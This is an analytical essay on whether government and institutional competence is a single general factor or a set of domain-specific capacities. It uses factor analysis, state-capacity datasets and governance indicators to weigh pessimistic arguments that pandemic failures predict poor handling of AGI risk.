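# Whether institutional competence is one general factor or many domain-specific capacities

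## What would it mean for competence to be one general factor?

In February 2020 the United States government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out COVID-19 test kits that some public health laboratories could not get to work, a failure examined in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). In May the government launched Operation Warp Speed, and by December two of the vaccines it backed had emergency authorisation, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Anyone forecasting the government's next performance has to decide which of these two cases to rely on.

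The choice depends on whether institutional competence is largely one thing. Institutional competence is how well governments, agencies, firms and other organisations achieve the aims they set or are given. If it is mostly one general quality, a country's record in one area is a fair guide to its record in others, and the vaccines and the test kits are two noisy measurements of that quality. If it is a collection of separate capacities, success with one vaccine predicts success with the next and little else. The argument that a society which mishandled the pandemic will also mishandle artificial intelligence holds only if the general view is at least roughly right.

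### Competence, capacity and domains

The nearest established concept in political science is state capacity, a state's ability to do what it decides to do, such as collect taxes, keep order and deliver services. It is narrower than competence because it leaves out firms and other private organisations, as well as the quality of the decisions. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Hanson and Sigman insist on separating capacity from decisions. They want to measure a state's resources and organisation regardless of how politicians use them, because a measure based on results would confuse a state that cannot act with one that has decided not to. A health ministry with excellent laboratories that decides against mass testing has lost none of its capacity, though it may still have failed at its job.

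A domain is a kind of task for which performance can be judged separately, such as disease testing, tax collection or AI regulation. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice. Vaccine development and disease testing can count as two domains or as one, "public health", and someone who divides tasks very finely will find many closely related domains in which performance rises and falls together. But a high correlation between performance in two kinds of tax collection is weak evidence of a link between tax collection and disease control.

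Scholars of the state have disagreed for decades about whether to speak of capacity or capacities. Skocpol, in *Bringing the State Back In* (1985), preferred the plural and thought unevenness across policy areas might be one of the most important facts about a state's power. She quoted the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who saw no reason to assume in advance that a state is equally strong in all policies. For example, a state may be able to build an efficient transport network but be unable to change its medical system. Krasner still allowed that some advanced economies have more powerful states than others overall. More recently, an article from the Economics Observatory, a British website on economic policy, noted how much capacity varies across countries, functions and time, and concluded that in this sense there is "no single, unified capacity". Hanson and Sigman seek a middle position.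 They define state capacity by a few core functions (protection from external threats, internal order, basic administration and infrastructure, and raising revenue) and aim to measure the overlap between the abilities behind them.

### The one-factor model

A simple equation makes the disagreement more tractable:

performance of country *i* in domain *j* = (loading of domain *j*) × (general competence of country *i*) + (a part specific to country *i* in domain *j*)

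General competence here means the general factor, a single variable that statisticians can't observe directly but infer because it accounts for part of the correlation between performances in different domains. The loading is the strength of the link between that factor and performance in one domain. The specific part covers everything else, including a good agency head, an unusual law, luck and scoring errors. The simplest version of the model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to one another and to the general factor, so any correlation between domains must come from the general factor.

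The arithmetic is easiest with standardised scores, which put every domain on the same scale. The average country scores zero, and the unit is one standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). If scores follow a bell curve, about five in six countries score above −1. On this scale, the square of a domain's loading is the share of the variation between countries in that domain that is associated with general competence. If the loading is 0.7, that share is 49%, and the remaining 51% belongs to the specific part.

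If every loading were 1, countries would rank in the same order in every domain, and performance in one domain would predict performance in all the others, whereas if every loading were 0, it would predict nothing about them. Whether competence is one factor or many is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the size of the loadings. The unevenness that Skocpol and the Economics Observatory point to rules out loadings of 1, which hardly anyone defends, but it does not show whether a typical loading is 0.3 or 0.8, which is what a forecaster needs to know. The loadings also determine how uneven a single government's performance will be. If they were all 0.7, about half the variation in performance would be between countries and the other half between tasks within each country.

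Loadings can also differ a great deal between domains. Hanson and Sigman use a more general form of the same equation and 21 indicators to estimate countries' state capacity from 1960 to 2015. Their estimate has a correlation of 0.83 with the World Bank's rating of a country's statistical system, 0.81 with the quality of the bureaucracy, and 0.66 with tax revenue as a share of the economy, but only 0.26 with soldiers per thousand people and 0.03 with police officers per thousand people. One explanation they offer is that weak or embattled states hire more soldiers and police, which makes headcounts a poor measure of ability. A low loading can therefore result from either a bad measure or a separate skill.

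### The origin in intelligence testing

The method comes from the study of intelligence. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell musical tones apart. Every pair correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics with French down to 0.40 for music with telling tones apart. Spearman proposed that each performance had a general part common to all of them and a part specific to itself. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that the general part accounted for 99% of the differences between children in classics, 74% in mathematics, 49% in music and 19% in telling weights apart.

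The correction for errors matters for institutions too, because nobody measures government performance very precisely. Spearman demonstrated it with a shooting target. A man and a woman each fired several times at the same series of numbered bands, so the true correlation between the bands they aimed at was 1, but the numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives almost exactly 1. Imprecise measurement can therefore make a general factor look weaker than it is. Errors shared by two sets of scores can make it look stronger, and Spearman worried that the people grading the children he studied might have had the same prejudices.

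His theory failed in its strict form. It predicted that tests would be uncorrelated after controlling for the single factor, but larger collections of tests still showed some correlation, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Psychologists responded by adding more factors. Government competence may well have the same structure, somewhere between one general factor and many separate capacities. Tax collection and customs, for example, could share something that neither shares with disease control. A country's record on one task would then be a good guide to its performance on similar tasks and a poorer guide to its performance on dissimilar ones.

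### How well one performance predicts another

In the one-factor model, the correlation between two domains is the product of their loadings. The Personality Project, a teaching site on personality psychology, presents this as a rule for tracing paths, in which you multiply the links that connect two variables through a shared cause. If every loading is 0.7, any two domains correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

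Take a country that is one standard deviation below average in one domain. The best forecast for its score in another is −0.49, still below average but only about half as far. Actual scores scatter around that forecast with a standard deviation of 0.87 (the square root of 1 − 0.49²), which is wide enough for about 29% of such countries to come out above average. Other correlations give other odds, again assuming bell-shaped scores:

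| Correlation between the domains | Loading, if the same in both | Forecast for a country at −1 | Chance that it is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.2 | 42% |
| 0.49 | 0.7 | −0.49 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | −0.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0% |

The correlation between two domains determines how reliably a country's bad performance in one predicts below-average performance in the other. At a correlation of 0.2, the prediction is barely better than a coin toss. At 0.49, which would count as strong in most social science, it would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. At 0.8, it would be wrong for roughly one country in eleven.

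These odds also show that a single contrast proves little. Suppose that the United States was above the average country on vaccines in 2020 and below it on testing. With a correlation of 0.49, about a third of all countries would be above average in one of two domains and below average in the other. At 0.8 the share would be 20%, and at 0.2 it would be 44%. Such a split is only about twice as likely if capacities are mostly separate as it is if there is a powerful general factor, so it is only weak evidence for separate capacities. Spearman made the same point when he wrote that a correlation is a measured tendency and that, "so far from excluding deviations, it proclaims them". His example was the best musician in one of his schools, who was far from the top in other subjects.

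Averaging a country's scores over several domains measures the general factor better, because the specific parts tend to cancel while the general part remains. Spearman relied on this when he pooled three gradings of children's intelligence and three tests of their senses, which raised the correlation between the two from an average of 0.38 to 0.66. If every domain has a loading of 0.7, one domain correlates with the general factor at 0.7, and the average of five domains correlates with it at 0.91. The forecast for a sixth domain is still limited by that domain's own loading, so the five-domain average correlates with it at 0.91 × 0.7, or about 0.64. A country one standard deviation below average on the five-domain average has a 20% chance of being above average in the sixth, compared with 29% for a country that far below average in a single domain.

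More evidence about old domains cannot push the correlation above 0.7, the new domain's loading on the general factor. Even a country known with certainty to be one standard deviation below average in general competence would have a 16% chance of performing above average in the new domain. Nobody knows the loading for a new problem, because estimating it takes scores from many countries in that domain and no country has yet faced the problem. If the loading turned out to be 0.3 instead of 0.7, the same five-domain record would correlate with the new performance at only 0.27, and a country one standard deviation below average on that record would have a 39% chance of an above-average result. A forecaster can therefore judge a country's general competence correctly and still have little basis for predicting how it will handle a new problem.

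### Low, correlated and singly caused

People who talk about general competence often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that competence is low, that it is correlated across domains, and that the correlation has a single cause.

Correlations between countries' scores show how countries perform relative to each other. Standardising the scores removes their overall level, so if every country had taken two months longer to organise testing in 2020, the correlations would be the same. Competence is low when performance falls short of what a problem demands, and even the best country in the world can fall short. This distinction between relative and absolute performance matters most for civilizational adequacy, the degree to which humanity's institutions, taken together, do what a serious problem requires. Humanity has no other civilization to be ranked against, so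 correlations between countries can neither establish nor refute that its institutions are inadequate. Someone who believes that nearly all governments do nearly everything badly can forecast failure at a new task without assuming a general factor, but the forecast does require assuming that the new task will be about as hard for governments as the old ones were.

The step from correlation to a single cause has caused the most trouble in psychology. Shalizi points out that, as a matter of algebra, a general factor appears whenever all the correlations in a set are positive. He generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, simulated matching scores for 1,000 people, and ran a standard factor analysis. One factor described 56% of the variation, though the scores had no common cause. The average across 1,000 repetitions with new random correlations was 47%. So a finding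 that one factor describes half of the variation in governance scores would add little to what the correlations already showed.

A real, stable pattern of correlations also need not have a single cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1914 that tests correlate positively if each draws on many small, independent abilities and shares some of them with other tests. Governments' capacities might likewise share trained staff, reliable records, money and public trust. One capacity might also help to build another, as when tax revenue pays for the officials who collect the next year's taxes. Spearman left the nature of his general factor as "a later and very different task".

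For some purposes, the cause of a general factor doesn't matter. A LessWrong discussion of Shalizi's essay, *g a statistical myth*, quotes a reply by a critic named Dalliard, who holds that whether people can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence is independent of what produces the ranking in the brain. Similarly, an insurer or lender who wants a rough score for governments at familiar tasks doesn't need to know what produces the differences between them. The cause does matter when the task is new. A loading measured on taxes, roads and vaccines carries over to an unfamiliar problem only if that problem draws on the same underlying capacities, and a forecaster has to know what those capacities are to judge whether it does.

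## Why do some people expect AI risk to be handled as badly as other problems?

The most detailed argument that past failures predict future ones comes from people who think advanced AI could kill everyone. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, developed the best-known version, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. They argue that AGI will lead to disaster by default, that avoiding this would require many separate successes from institutions, and that the pandemic showed how rarely those institutions succeed.

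### Many conditions and one common cause

These pessimists start with a list of conditions for survival. There has to be a way to use early AGI systems to protect the world from more dangerous ones, and a leading developer has to know of it and accept it. That developer needs time, so it must be several years ahead of its competitors, or they must be careful enough not to race. Governments must not blunder and ruin the plan. Researchers have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and they have to do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. Managers under great pressure have to tell real solutions from fake ones. Staff who notice danger signs need enough standing for others to listen, and nobody can leak the technology.

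The chance of success depends on how correlated the conditions are, as well as on how many there are. If ten conditions each have an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is 1 in 1,024 if they are independent, but 1 in 2 if they all depend on the same thing. The pessimists accept this, and think the conditions are correlated through general competence, because a civilization that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others.

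The correlation makes the forecast much less gloomy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and has a 99% chance of meeting each condition, and a 90% chance that it is not competent and has only a 30% chance of meeting each one. The average chance of meeting any one condition is then about 37%. Someone who treated ten such conditions as independent would put the chance of meeting them all at 0.005%. The correct answer is 9%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that humanity is competent. Ten more conditions would only lower it to 8%, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the chance that humanity is competent and hardly at all on the number of conditions.

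Pessimists cite COVID-19 as evidence that institutional competence is low. They point out that the US federal government obstructed private testing, seized protective equipment that states had bought, and advised the public against using such equipment. They also cite AI research, where they see a small minority working on alignment and few of those people tackling the hardest parts. Some have concluded from all this that the chance of catastrophe is above 90%.

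The argument's proponents say it could fail only if humanity rapidly becomes much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. In the one-factor model, this would mean that the part of performance specific to AI has a large positive value. The proponents suspect that many people assume this without noticing. Engineers who can see that the technical work is going badly trust that policy is in good hands, while policy specialists put the same trust in the engineers.

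### Gain-of-function research as a test case

Many people expect a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real, to improve the handling of AI risk. Pessimists reply that the recent pandemic was such an event, and they ask what governments did afterward about gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more infectious or deadly in order to study them.

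Gain-of-function research on viruses should have been easy to ban. Much of the money comes from governments, no large industry profits from the work, and few scientists depend on it. Everyone had seen from COVID-19 what a new virus could do, whether or not a laboratory was involved. Yet in October 2022 there was no global ban, and the United States was still funding research that pessimists thought increased the danger. AI looks harder to control in each of these respects. Companies expect enormous profits from it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract than a pandemic that has already happened. If governments could not control virus research even after a pandemic, an AI accident is unlikely to make them control AI.

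That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that governments would have done an easy task if they could. Politicians may leave an obscure area of laboratory work alone because few voters or officials care about it. AI regulation has powerful opponents, but presidents and defence ministries are paying attention to AI. Two and a half years is also too short a time to judge by, since American campaigners often plan on six to ten years to get a major law passed and expect failures along the way. Congress did drop a proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a large spending bill, apparently in part because there was little public pressure to keep it. That was a failure of lobbying as much as of government.

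A warning shot, such as an alarming accident, might also persuade the leading AI companies to slow down or adopt particular safety techniques even if governments did nothing. Some of the pessimists put more hope in companies than in states. Gain-of-function research offers little evidence about this possibility because it has no comparable group of companies.

### The law of continued failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described the general principle behind this reasoning before the pandemic, in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He called it the law of continued failure. His example is a country that uses each person's nine-digit number as the password to their bank accounts and credit applications. He argues that such a country will not correct its course after a hundred million of the numbers leak, because a country competent enough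 to respond well would have been competent enough to avoid the mistake. He allows that a system that does nearly everything right and fails at only one or two steps may well improve after a shock, but he thinks that massive and obvious failures almost never lead to sudden competence.

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a company with a badly insecure product, a security expert named Coral explains the curve in terms of odds. If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold brings them to 200,000 to 1, which is still practically hopeless. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance of success to 47%. A warning shot could therefore do real good without making a visible difference, if the starting odds were bad enough. Optimists and pessimists disagree about where on this curve governments start,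 which the arithmetic cannot settle.

The law is also narrower than the argument about AI requires. It implies that the same system, with the same incentives, will keep failing at the same sort of task, but not that a different system will fail at a different task. An agency that approves medical tests and a future AI regulator would have different staff, legal powers and incentives, so a forecaster needs some further reason to expect the regulator to share the agency's faults.

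Coral observes that "security mindset", a talent for seeing how a system could go wrong under attack, seems to be distinct from both general intelligence and programming skill. If it were not, she says, the internet would be far more secure. The rarity of this talent is a problem for AI safety if the field needs it, but the problem is domain-specific. A country could have a fine civil service and excellent hospitals and still put the wrong people in charge of AI.

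Some institutions do recover from disasters. *What did governments get right?*, an online discussion from 2013, cites the US Navy, which greatly tightened its safety procedures after it lost the submarine Thresher. The discussion adds that the navy has never lost a submarine certified under the resulting programme, SUBSAFE. Yudkowsky could answer that the navy was already doing most things right, which would make it one of his exceptions. That may be true, but it exposes a weakness in the law. Unless someone decides before a disaster which institutions are nearly competent and which are hopeless, every recovery can be treated as an exception and every relapse as confirmation.

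### Competence at one thing and not another

The most direct reply to the pessimists is that a government can be good at one task and bad at an easier one, because governments are large and diverse and difficulty is only one influence on how well they perform. On this view, the pandemic is one example rather than overwhelming evidence, so there might still be something like a 10% chance that governments will act sensibly on AGI. A milder version accepts that governments have a general factor of sanity but adds that a government's competence varies greatly from task to task.

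Both replies fit the one-factor model with loadings well below 1, and so does a good deal of pessimism. Even with loadings of 0.7, a country's poor performance in the pandemic would be a reason to expect below-average performance on AI. People who emphasise "great variance" and those who emphasise "general competence" may therefore agree on this model. Any real disagreement between them is about the size of the loadings.

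Optimists have also suggested reasons why governments might handle AI better than their general competence would predict. Governments see AI as a matter of national security, which tends to get their attention. Some of the proposed measures resemble things they already do, such as imposing sanctions, breaking up large companies or paying for computing power. Advisers who worry about AI will become more senior with time. None of these reasons is decisive, and a government that does what it knows how to do could make matters worse, for example by funding a faster race with China.

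Pessimists argue that AGI is harder to handle than any of the problems optimists cite as government successes, such as preparing computers for the year 2000 and negotiating arms-control treaties. Nuclear weapons, for instance, need uranium and rare industrial equipment, which made it easier for a few great powers to limit their spread, while much of AI is software that anyone can copy. Nuclear weapons also earn their owners no money, but AI could earn more and more as it became more powerful, up to some unknown point at which it became catastrophic.

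This answer may be right, but it concerns difficulty rather than correlation. If handling AGI well requires better performance than any government has ever managed, even a government with an excellent record would probably fail, and it would hardly matter whether competence is one factor or many. How governments handled the pandemic would add little to the forecast. If AGI is only as hard as the problems governments have sometimes solved, the forecast depends on how alike those problems are, which is the question the difficulty argument was supposed to settle.

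### The pandemic as a rehearsal for gradual progress

AI safety researchers have also used the pandemic to test the hope that gradual progress in AI, which they call a slow takeoff, will be safer than a sudden leap. On one definition, a slow takeoff means the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A slow takeoff would give institutions time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem.

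Governments had experience and warning with COVID-19, as they might with slow AI progress, and mostly wasted both. They had already seen SARS, swine flu and Ebola. Despite clear warnings in February 2020, many countries lost a month they could have used to stock up on protective equipment and expand testing. As late as March, journalists were writing that the disease was no worse than flu. People could make similar mistakes with AI. For example, someone with a harmless robot at home might conclude that worries about more powerful systems are overblown. Unless institutions improve, slow AI progress might not be much safer than fast progress.

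The comparison between COVID-19 and AI risk has several weak points. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a problem that develops over years. But an epidemic creates an emergency that forces decisions, and a slow AI takeoff might never do so.

Nobody can stop new diseases from ever appearing, so governments have to limit the harm once one spreads, but developers can decide not to release a dangerous AI system. The handling of AI risk is therefore better compared with the precautions that governments took, or neglected, before COVID-19 appeared than with their response to it.

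A weaker objection is that governments faced unfamiliar problems in the pandemic, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, while the underlying causes of misalignment will probably stay much the same as AI systems improve. Governments also failed at problems they knew well, so unfamiliarity does not excuse much.

Some people think the pandemic resembles a sudden leap more than a slow takeoff, because the virus came to dominate daily life within weeks, whereas AI in a slow takeoff would do a lot of visible work in the economy long before it became dangerous. But the years of preparation before 2020 are closer to a slow takeoff, while the scramble that followed is closer to a takeoff lasting months. A forecaster interested in gradual AI progress should therefore give more weight to what governments did with the lessons of SARS than to their blunders in early 2020.

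Extrapolating from the pandemic doesn't even lead clearly to doom. Humanity handled COVID-19 badly by many standards but kept deaths to a fraction of what they might have been. Extrapolating mechanically from that record would suggest that AI will cause serious harm and that humanity will survive it. Pessimists can object that people had many chances to correct their mistakes during the pandemic and might have none with a hostile AGI. This objection is sound, but it again depends on what AGI would be like, not on how competent institutions are.

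### One civilization

In these arguments, "competence" sometimes means that of the United States, sometimes that of governments in general, and sometimes that of humanity. The difference matters because measuring whether competence in one domain correlates with competence in another requires comparing several units, such as countries, and there is only one humanity to measure.

A dispute in June 2020 arose because "civilization" can mean a particular civilization or human civilization as a whole. Covid infections were surging across the American South, and some people's explanation was that "our civilization" was inadequate and had lost the ability to do things. Critics replied that the European Union had been hit harder at first and had since done much better. Every country shares human civilization, so its inadequacy can't explain why the United States did worse than others. Defenders of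 the explanation answered that they meant a particular civilization. But Yudkowsky and others usually use the idea of civilizational inadequacy more broadly. They apply it to Japan's central bank as well as to American agencies, and they draw conclusions from it about how humanity will handle AI.

The claim can reasonably be read as being about the United States or about humanity, and each reading supports a different conclusion. If it is about the United States, comparisons with other countries can test it. A strong general factor would then make the American pandemic response informative about American AI policy, but would leave open how China or Britain will deal with AI. If the claim is about humanity, differences between countries don't refute it, since even the best country may fall short. American failures don't establish it either, and Taiwan's low death rate shows that ordinary human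 institutions could control the virus far better than most did.

Whose competence matters most also depends on the problem. One good vaccine can serve the whole world, so the best developer's performance matters more than the average. If a single reckless company could cause an AI catastrophe, the outcome would depend on the worst developer, or on whether anyone could stop that developer. Average competence would be a poor guide to the outcome in both cases.

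Two problems facing a single civilization can be correlated in the sense that learning humanity failed at one should lower a forecaster's estimate of its chances of solving the other. Pessimists rely on this kind of correlation when they treat the ability to solve one problem as evidence of the ability to solve others. The inference is justified if the problems share some cause of success or failure.

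Yudkowsky's own explanation of why civilizations fail is mixed on that point, because it implies that the same civilization can do well in one system and badly in another. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he examines one system at a time, looking at what the people inside it know and what they stand to gain. Some decision-makers get no personal benefit from making the right choice, and others can't tell which experts to believe. In some systems, many people would have to change their behaviour together, and anyone who changed alone would lose out. Yudkowsky argues that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy deprived Japan of a great deal of economic growth, while the officials responsible had little to gain from correcting it. But he also thinks that almost nobody can reliably beat the market price of a heavily traded share, because anyone who spots an error can make money by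 trading on it.

If incentives explain why institutions succeed or fail, a forecaster should look first at the incentives around AI. These may well be bad, since companies profit from moving quickly while much of the risk falls on other people. That would be a good reason for pessimism regardless of how the pandemic was handled. The pandemic is relevant where the two problems share an incentive. For example, if officials expect more blame for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, they could make worse decisions about both medical tests and AI systems. Shared incentives like this would make how well one problem is handled correlate with how well another is, but only among the problems they affect.

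### What a record of failures can show

In a simple case, we can calculate how much a civilization's record should change a forecast. Suppose every problem ends in success or failure, and all problems share one unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The chance of success on the first problem is then 1/2. Averaged over all possible rates, the chance of a failure followed by a success is 1/6. The chance of an initial failure is 1/2, so the chance of success after one failure is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

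If all problems share one unknown success rate, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next problem at the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of problems so far plus two. Five failures give 1/7, while three failures and two successes give 3/7. If each problem instead has its own unrelated rate, earlier results carry no information about the next problem, and its chance of success stays at 1/2.

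A forecaster who doesn't know which of these two descriptions is true can start by giving each a probability of one half. The record then affects the forecast by changing both the estimated success rate and the probability that the rate is shared. Five straight failures have a probability of 1/6 if the rate is shared and 1/32 if the rates are unrelated, so they raise the probability of a shared rate from 50% to 84%. Three failures and two successes, in any given order, have a probability of 1/60 with a shared rate and 1/32 with unrelated rates, so they lower the probability of a shared rate from 50% to 35%.

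| Record so far | Chance of success next time, shared rate | Chance of success next time, unrelated rates | Chance of success next time, undecided forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One failure | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| Five failures | 14% | 50% | 20% |
| Three failures, two successes | 43% | 50% | 48% |

The model is very simplified, since real problems differ in difficulty, few end in plain success or failure, and the truth probably lies between one shared rate and entirely unrelated ones. But the last two rows show how much the choice of cases matters. An undecided forecaster who sees five failures should expect the next problem to end in failure too, whereas one who sees three failures and two successes should have almost no view about it.

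These calculations also assume that nobody chose the cases for how they turned out. But someone who wants to illustrate incompetence will look for failures, and any large civilization has some. A critic could list five failures for a civilization that has failed at 5 problems out of 100, or for one that has failed at 95. If all problems share one success rate, the chance of success next time, estimated from the full records, would be 94% in the first civilization and 6% in the second, but the two lists would look the same. A list made only of failures can therefore make competence look both lower and more uniform than it is.

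News coverage creates the same problem on a larger scale. *What did governments get right?* opens with two imaginary worlds. In one, governments are hopelessly incompetent and journalists have room for only a fraction of the failures. In the other, governments are mostly competent and journalists report the exceptions because bad news sells. The average person hears of one government failure a day in both worlds and can't tell them apart. Successes are also harder to notice, particularly when the result is that nothing happens. Its contributors mention the sewers that keep cholera out of cities and the containment of SARS in 2003, which got little celebration.

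A list of successes would mislead in the opposite direction. Many of the examples in that discussion are routine services, and one contributor objects that running an effective police force is very different from responding to an alien invasion, so good policing may be weak evidence of how a government will handle a surprising new threat. A fair test would fix the list of problems before looking at the results, count both successes and failures, and cover both routine work and emergencies. It would also have to compare many countries to measure whether governments that do one thing well tend to do others well.

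## Are countries that are good at one task of government good at the others?

Worldwide, they usually are. States that collect taxes well also tend to keep order, hold regular censuses and employ capable officials, and studies comparing many countries find one strong general dimension behind these abilities. But the correlation partly reflects how experts rate governments, and much of it comes from the gap between rich, stable states and poor or collapsing ones. Among rich states alone, success at one task is probably a much weaker guide to success at another.

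### Twenty-one indicators and one dimension

Hanson and Sigman ran the most direct test. They began with three abilities that every modern state needs and that could plausibly be separate: raising revenue, controlling territory by force, and running an administration. For each ability they collected several indicators, such as tax revenue, military spending, how often the state holds a census, and experts' ratings of the bureaucracy. The 21 indicators cover up to 163 countries a year and contain 94,135 values in all, but the typical country has data for only 12 of the 21 in a given year.

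Hanson and Sigman then fitted models with one, two and three underlying dimensions. They ran several simulations for each model, and each simulation tried many possible loadings and country scores, concentrating on values that fitted the data. A model has converged, and its results can be used, when all its simulations settle on the same range of values. The one-dimensional model converged consistently, but the models with two or three dimensions usually did not. Hanson and Sigman concluded that the three abilities are distinct in theory but hard to separate in practice.

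Most of the indicators have a fairly strong correlation with the resulting measure of capacity:

| Indicator | Correlation with overall capacity |
|---|---|
| Quality of the statistical system | 0.83 |
| Quality of the bureaucracy | 0.81 |
| Impartial public administration | 0.80 |
| Law and order | 0.77 |
| State's monopoly on the use of force | 0.74 |
| Military spending per person | 0.70 |
| Tax revenue as a share of the economy | 0.66 |
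| Frequency of censuses | 0.59 |
| Age of the state | 0.42 |
| Soldiers per thousand people | 0.26 |
| Police officers per thousand people | 0.03 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from trade | −0.67 |

The last correlation is negative because customs duties are easy to collect, so weak states depend on them more.

Each of these correlations is approximately a factor loading, so multiplying two of them roughly estimates the correlation between two tasks. Law and order should correlate with tax revenue at about 0.77 × 0.66 = 0.51, and tax revenue with census-taking at about 0.39. A country one standard deviation below average in tax revenue would then have a 28% chance of being above average in law and order, and a 34% chance of being above average in census-taking. These figures slightly overstate the link between tasks, because each indicator is also part of the overall measure.

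Hanson and Sigman's single dimension covers only taxation, order and administration, because they left out results such as literacy and infant mortality. They examined whether it extends to other tasks by comparing their measure with variables they had not used to build it.

### Undeliverable letters

For one of these comparisons, the economist Alberto Chong and three colleagues mailed ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and recorded how many came back and how long they took. About 60% came back, and the average wait was about 228 days.

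Hanson and Sigman had the necessary data for 150 of the countries. Among countries with the same income per head, those that scored one point higher on capacity (about one standard deviation) returned 21 percentage points more of their letters and returned them 69 days sooner. Capacity and income together accounted for 45% of the variation in the share of letters returned. Income had no detectable effect on that share after controlling for capacity, so capacity alone explains nearly all of the 45%, which implies a correlation of about 0.67 between capacity and the share returned.

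This is some of the best evidence for a general factor. The economists counted returned letters, so nobody's opinion of a country could affect the result, and the correlation of 0.67 is as high as the correlations for many of the indicators that make up the measure. But returning a letter is routine clerical work that depends on conscientious staff and orderly procedures, much like keeping tax records or running a census. A strong link between these tasks is less surprising than a link between any of them and developing a vaccine.

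Capacity also predicts results decades later. Countries that scored a point higher in 1960 had about 12 fewer infant deaths per thousand in 2010, and their life expectancy was about five years longer, after adjusting for income in 1960, level of democracy and tax revenue. Capacity and these three variables together accounted for 53% of the variation in infant mortality but only 22% of the variation in road density.

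### The World Bank's six indicators

A long dispute over the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators concerns the same question. These scores, first published in 1999, rate more than 200 economies on six qualities: voice and accountability (roughly, how far citizens can choose their government and hold it to account), political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law, and control of corruption. They combine the opinions of households, business managers and experts from dozens of sources.

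Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, asked whether the six scores measure six different things and concluded that they appear to measure the same broad concept. They tried two explanations of the correlations between the scores. In one, a single unobserved quality, "good government", produces all six scores. In the other, some of the six qualities cause others, as when a lack of accountability allows corruption to grow. Both fitted the data well, which Langbein and Knack took as a sign that something was wrong with the indicators.

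Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), who compiled the indicators, replied in *Response to "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None"* that both explanations were bound to fit because both tests relied on the same correlations. They compared the problem to the link between education and earnings. People with degrees earn more, perhaps because universities teach useful skills or perhaps because able people are more likely to attend. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, but nobody would conclude that years of schooling and income are the same thing, or that the data on them are worthless.

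The reply is right about what correlations can prove. But both sides agree that the six scores are strongly correlated, so the reply doesn't weaken the case for treating a country's overall record as informative.

A more serious problem for forecasters is that the scores share sources. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Kaufmann and Kraay (2024) point out that many of their 35 sources contribute to more than one of the six indicators. If a risk-rating company is too harsh on a country in general, it can lower several of that country's scores at once. Kaufmann and Kraay give this as one reason for not publishing a single overall score, since some of the correlation between the six indicators may come from the sources rather than the governments.

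Two scores can correlate simply because they share some of the same data. Suppose that each score is the average of five answers, that one answer counts towards both scores, and that all the answers are unrelated to one another. The two scores will correlate at 0.2, even though the qualities they are supposed to measure are unrelated.

The World Bank increased this kind of overlap in December 2025. The old method counted each question towards only one of the six indicators. The new method, which Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, can count a question towards two. For example, a question to business managers about property rights now affects both regulatory quality and the rule of law. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this "mechanically increases the correlation" between the six indicators. The World Bank also recalculated all the scores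 back to 1996. A higher correlation in the new series than in the old one therefore doesn't show that competence has become more general.

The same revision introduced a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the best possible answer to every question in the sources with worldwide coverage, and 0 means the worst. The old scores only showed how a country compared with the world average, which the method fixed at zero every year. On the new scale, the world average for government effectiveness is in the low to mid 50s. This helps separate how competent governments are from how closely their competence at different tasks is correlated.

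### The halo effect

Like shared sources, the halo effect can make ratings exaggerate a general factor. A rater's overall impression of a country influences the scores they give its separate qualities. Hanson and Sigman, in *The State Capacity Dataset*, warn that an expert's opinion of a bureaucracy may depend on what they know about the country's economic growth. Similarly, someone who has never dealt with Norway's tax office may assume it is excellent because Norway is rich and well run.

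Raters' general impressions of countries could make a weak correlation between two qualities of government look fairly strong. Suppose the qualities really correlate at 0.3, but raters add the same general impression of each country to both scores. If this impression is unrelated to the real qualities and has half as much variance as each of them, the scores will correlate at (0.3 + 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.53.

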